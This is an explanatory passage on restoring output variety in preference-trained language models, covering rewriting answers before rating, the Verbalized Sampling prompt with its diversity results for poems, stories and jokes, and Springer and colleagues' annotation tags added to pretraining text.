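A developer could have one model rewrite both answers before raters see them. Raters would get used to the rewriting model's voice, but this wouldn't favour either answer because both would share it. This could suit questions of fact, but it would be a mistake for stories or advice, where the original wording is part of what users get.

Rewriting also has to preserve the original answer's errors and expressions of uncertainty. If the rewriting model changes "may" to "is", raters will judge a claim that the original answer didn't make, and if it corrects a mistake, they will reward an answer that was wrong. A paraphrase would keep some of the original style. A summary would hide more of it, but would also remove detail that raters may need.

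### Restoring variety after training

Some methods try to undo the narrowing of a model's answers without changing how raters judge them. Verbalized Sampling, from Zhang and colleagues, does this by changing the prompt. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks the model to "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for one joke. The software can then pick one of the five.

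Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because the most typical response depends on the request. For a single joke, it is the most typical joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities, it should be a set that resembles the range of jokes the model saw in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a set of US states with probabilities, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. When they asked for one state at a time, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

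A program that compares meanings measured the variety of poems, stories and jokes, and people rated how different the outputs in each pair were. The table gives the program's score out of 100, with people's average rating on a scale of 1 to 4 in brackets.

| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
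| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

The program measured answers from Verbalized Sampling as 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. For jokes, most of that gain came from asking for five answers at once. For stories, people noticed almost no improvement until the prompt also asked for probabilities. Users can increase the variety further by asking only for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%.

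The method works with any chatbot and needs no training, but the model has to write several answers for each one it delivers. The basic version also lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, though the quality scores came from an AI judge. A version that asked the model to reason first avoided this drop in quality in larger models.

The Verbalized Sampling prompt leaves the preference labels and the reward model unchanged. After preference training, the open model Tulu kept about 67% of its base model's variety in poems when given this prompt, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. Much of the variety was thus still available, but anyone who asked in the ordinary way would get a narrower range. A developer who trained the next model on the same labels would again reward the same typical answers.

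Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change the training instead. They add short tags to the pretraining text that describe its topic, setting, characters and other content, so the model learns to write tags as varied as that text. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer once the tags are given, but doesn't adjust how it chooses them. When asked for a story, the model first writes tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then a story that fits them.

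In the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary post-trained model and its base model. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. However, a developer must tag the pretraining text and train the model from scratch, since adding tags only in post-training recovered much less variety.

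Springer and colleagues post-trained their model only on example answers to imitate, without preference labels, so their results don't show whether the variety would last after training on labels from raters who favour typical or familiar text. Those raters could still prefer stories with familiar settings, and training on their preferences could teach the model to choose the tags for those settings more often.
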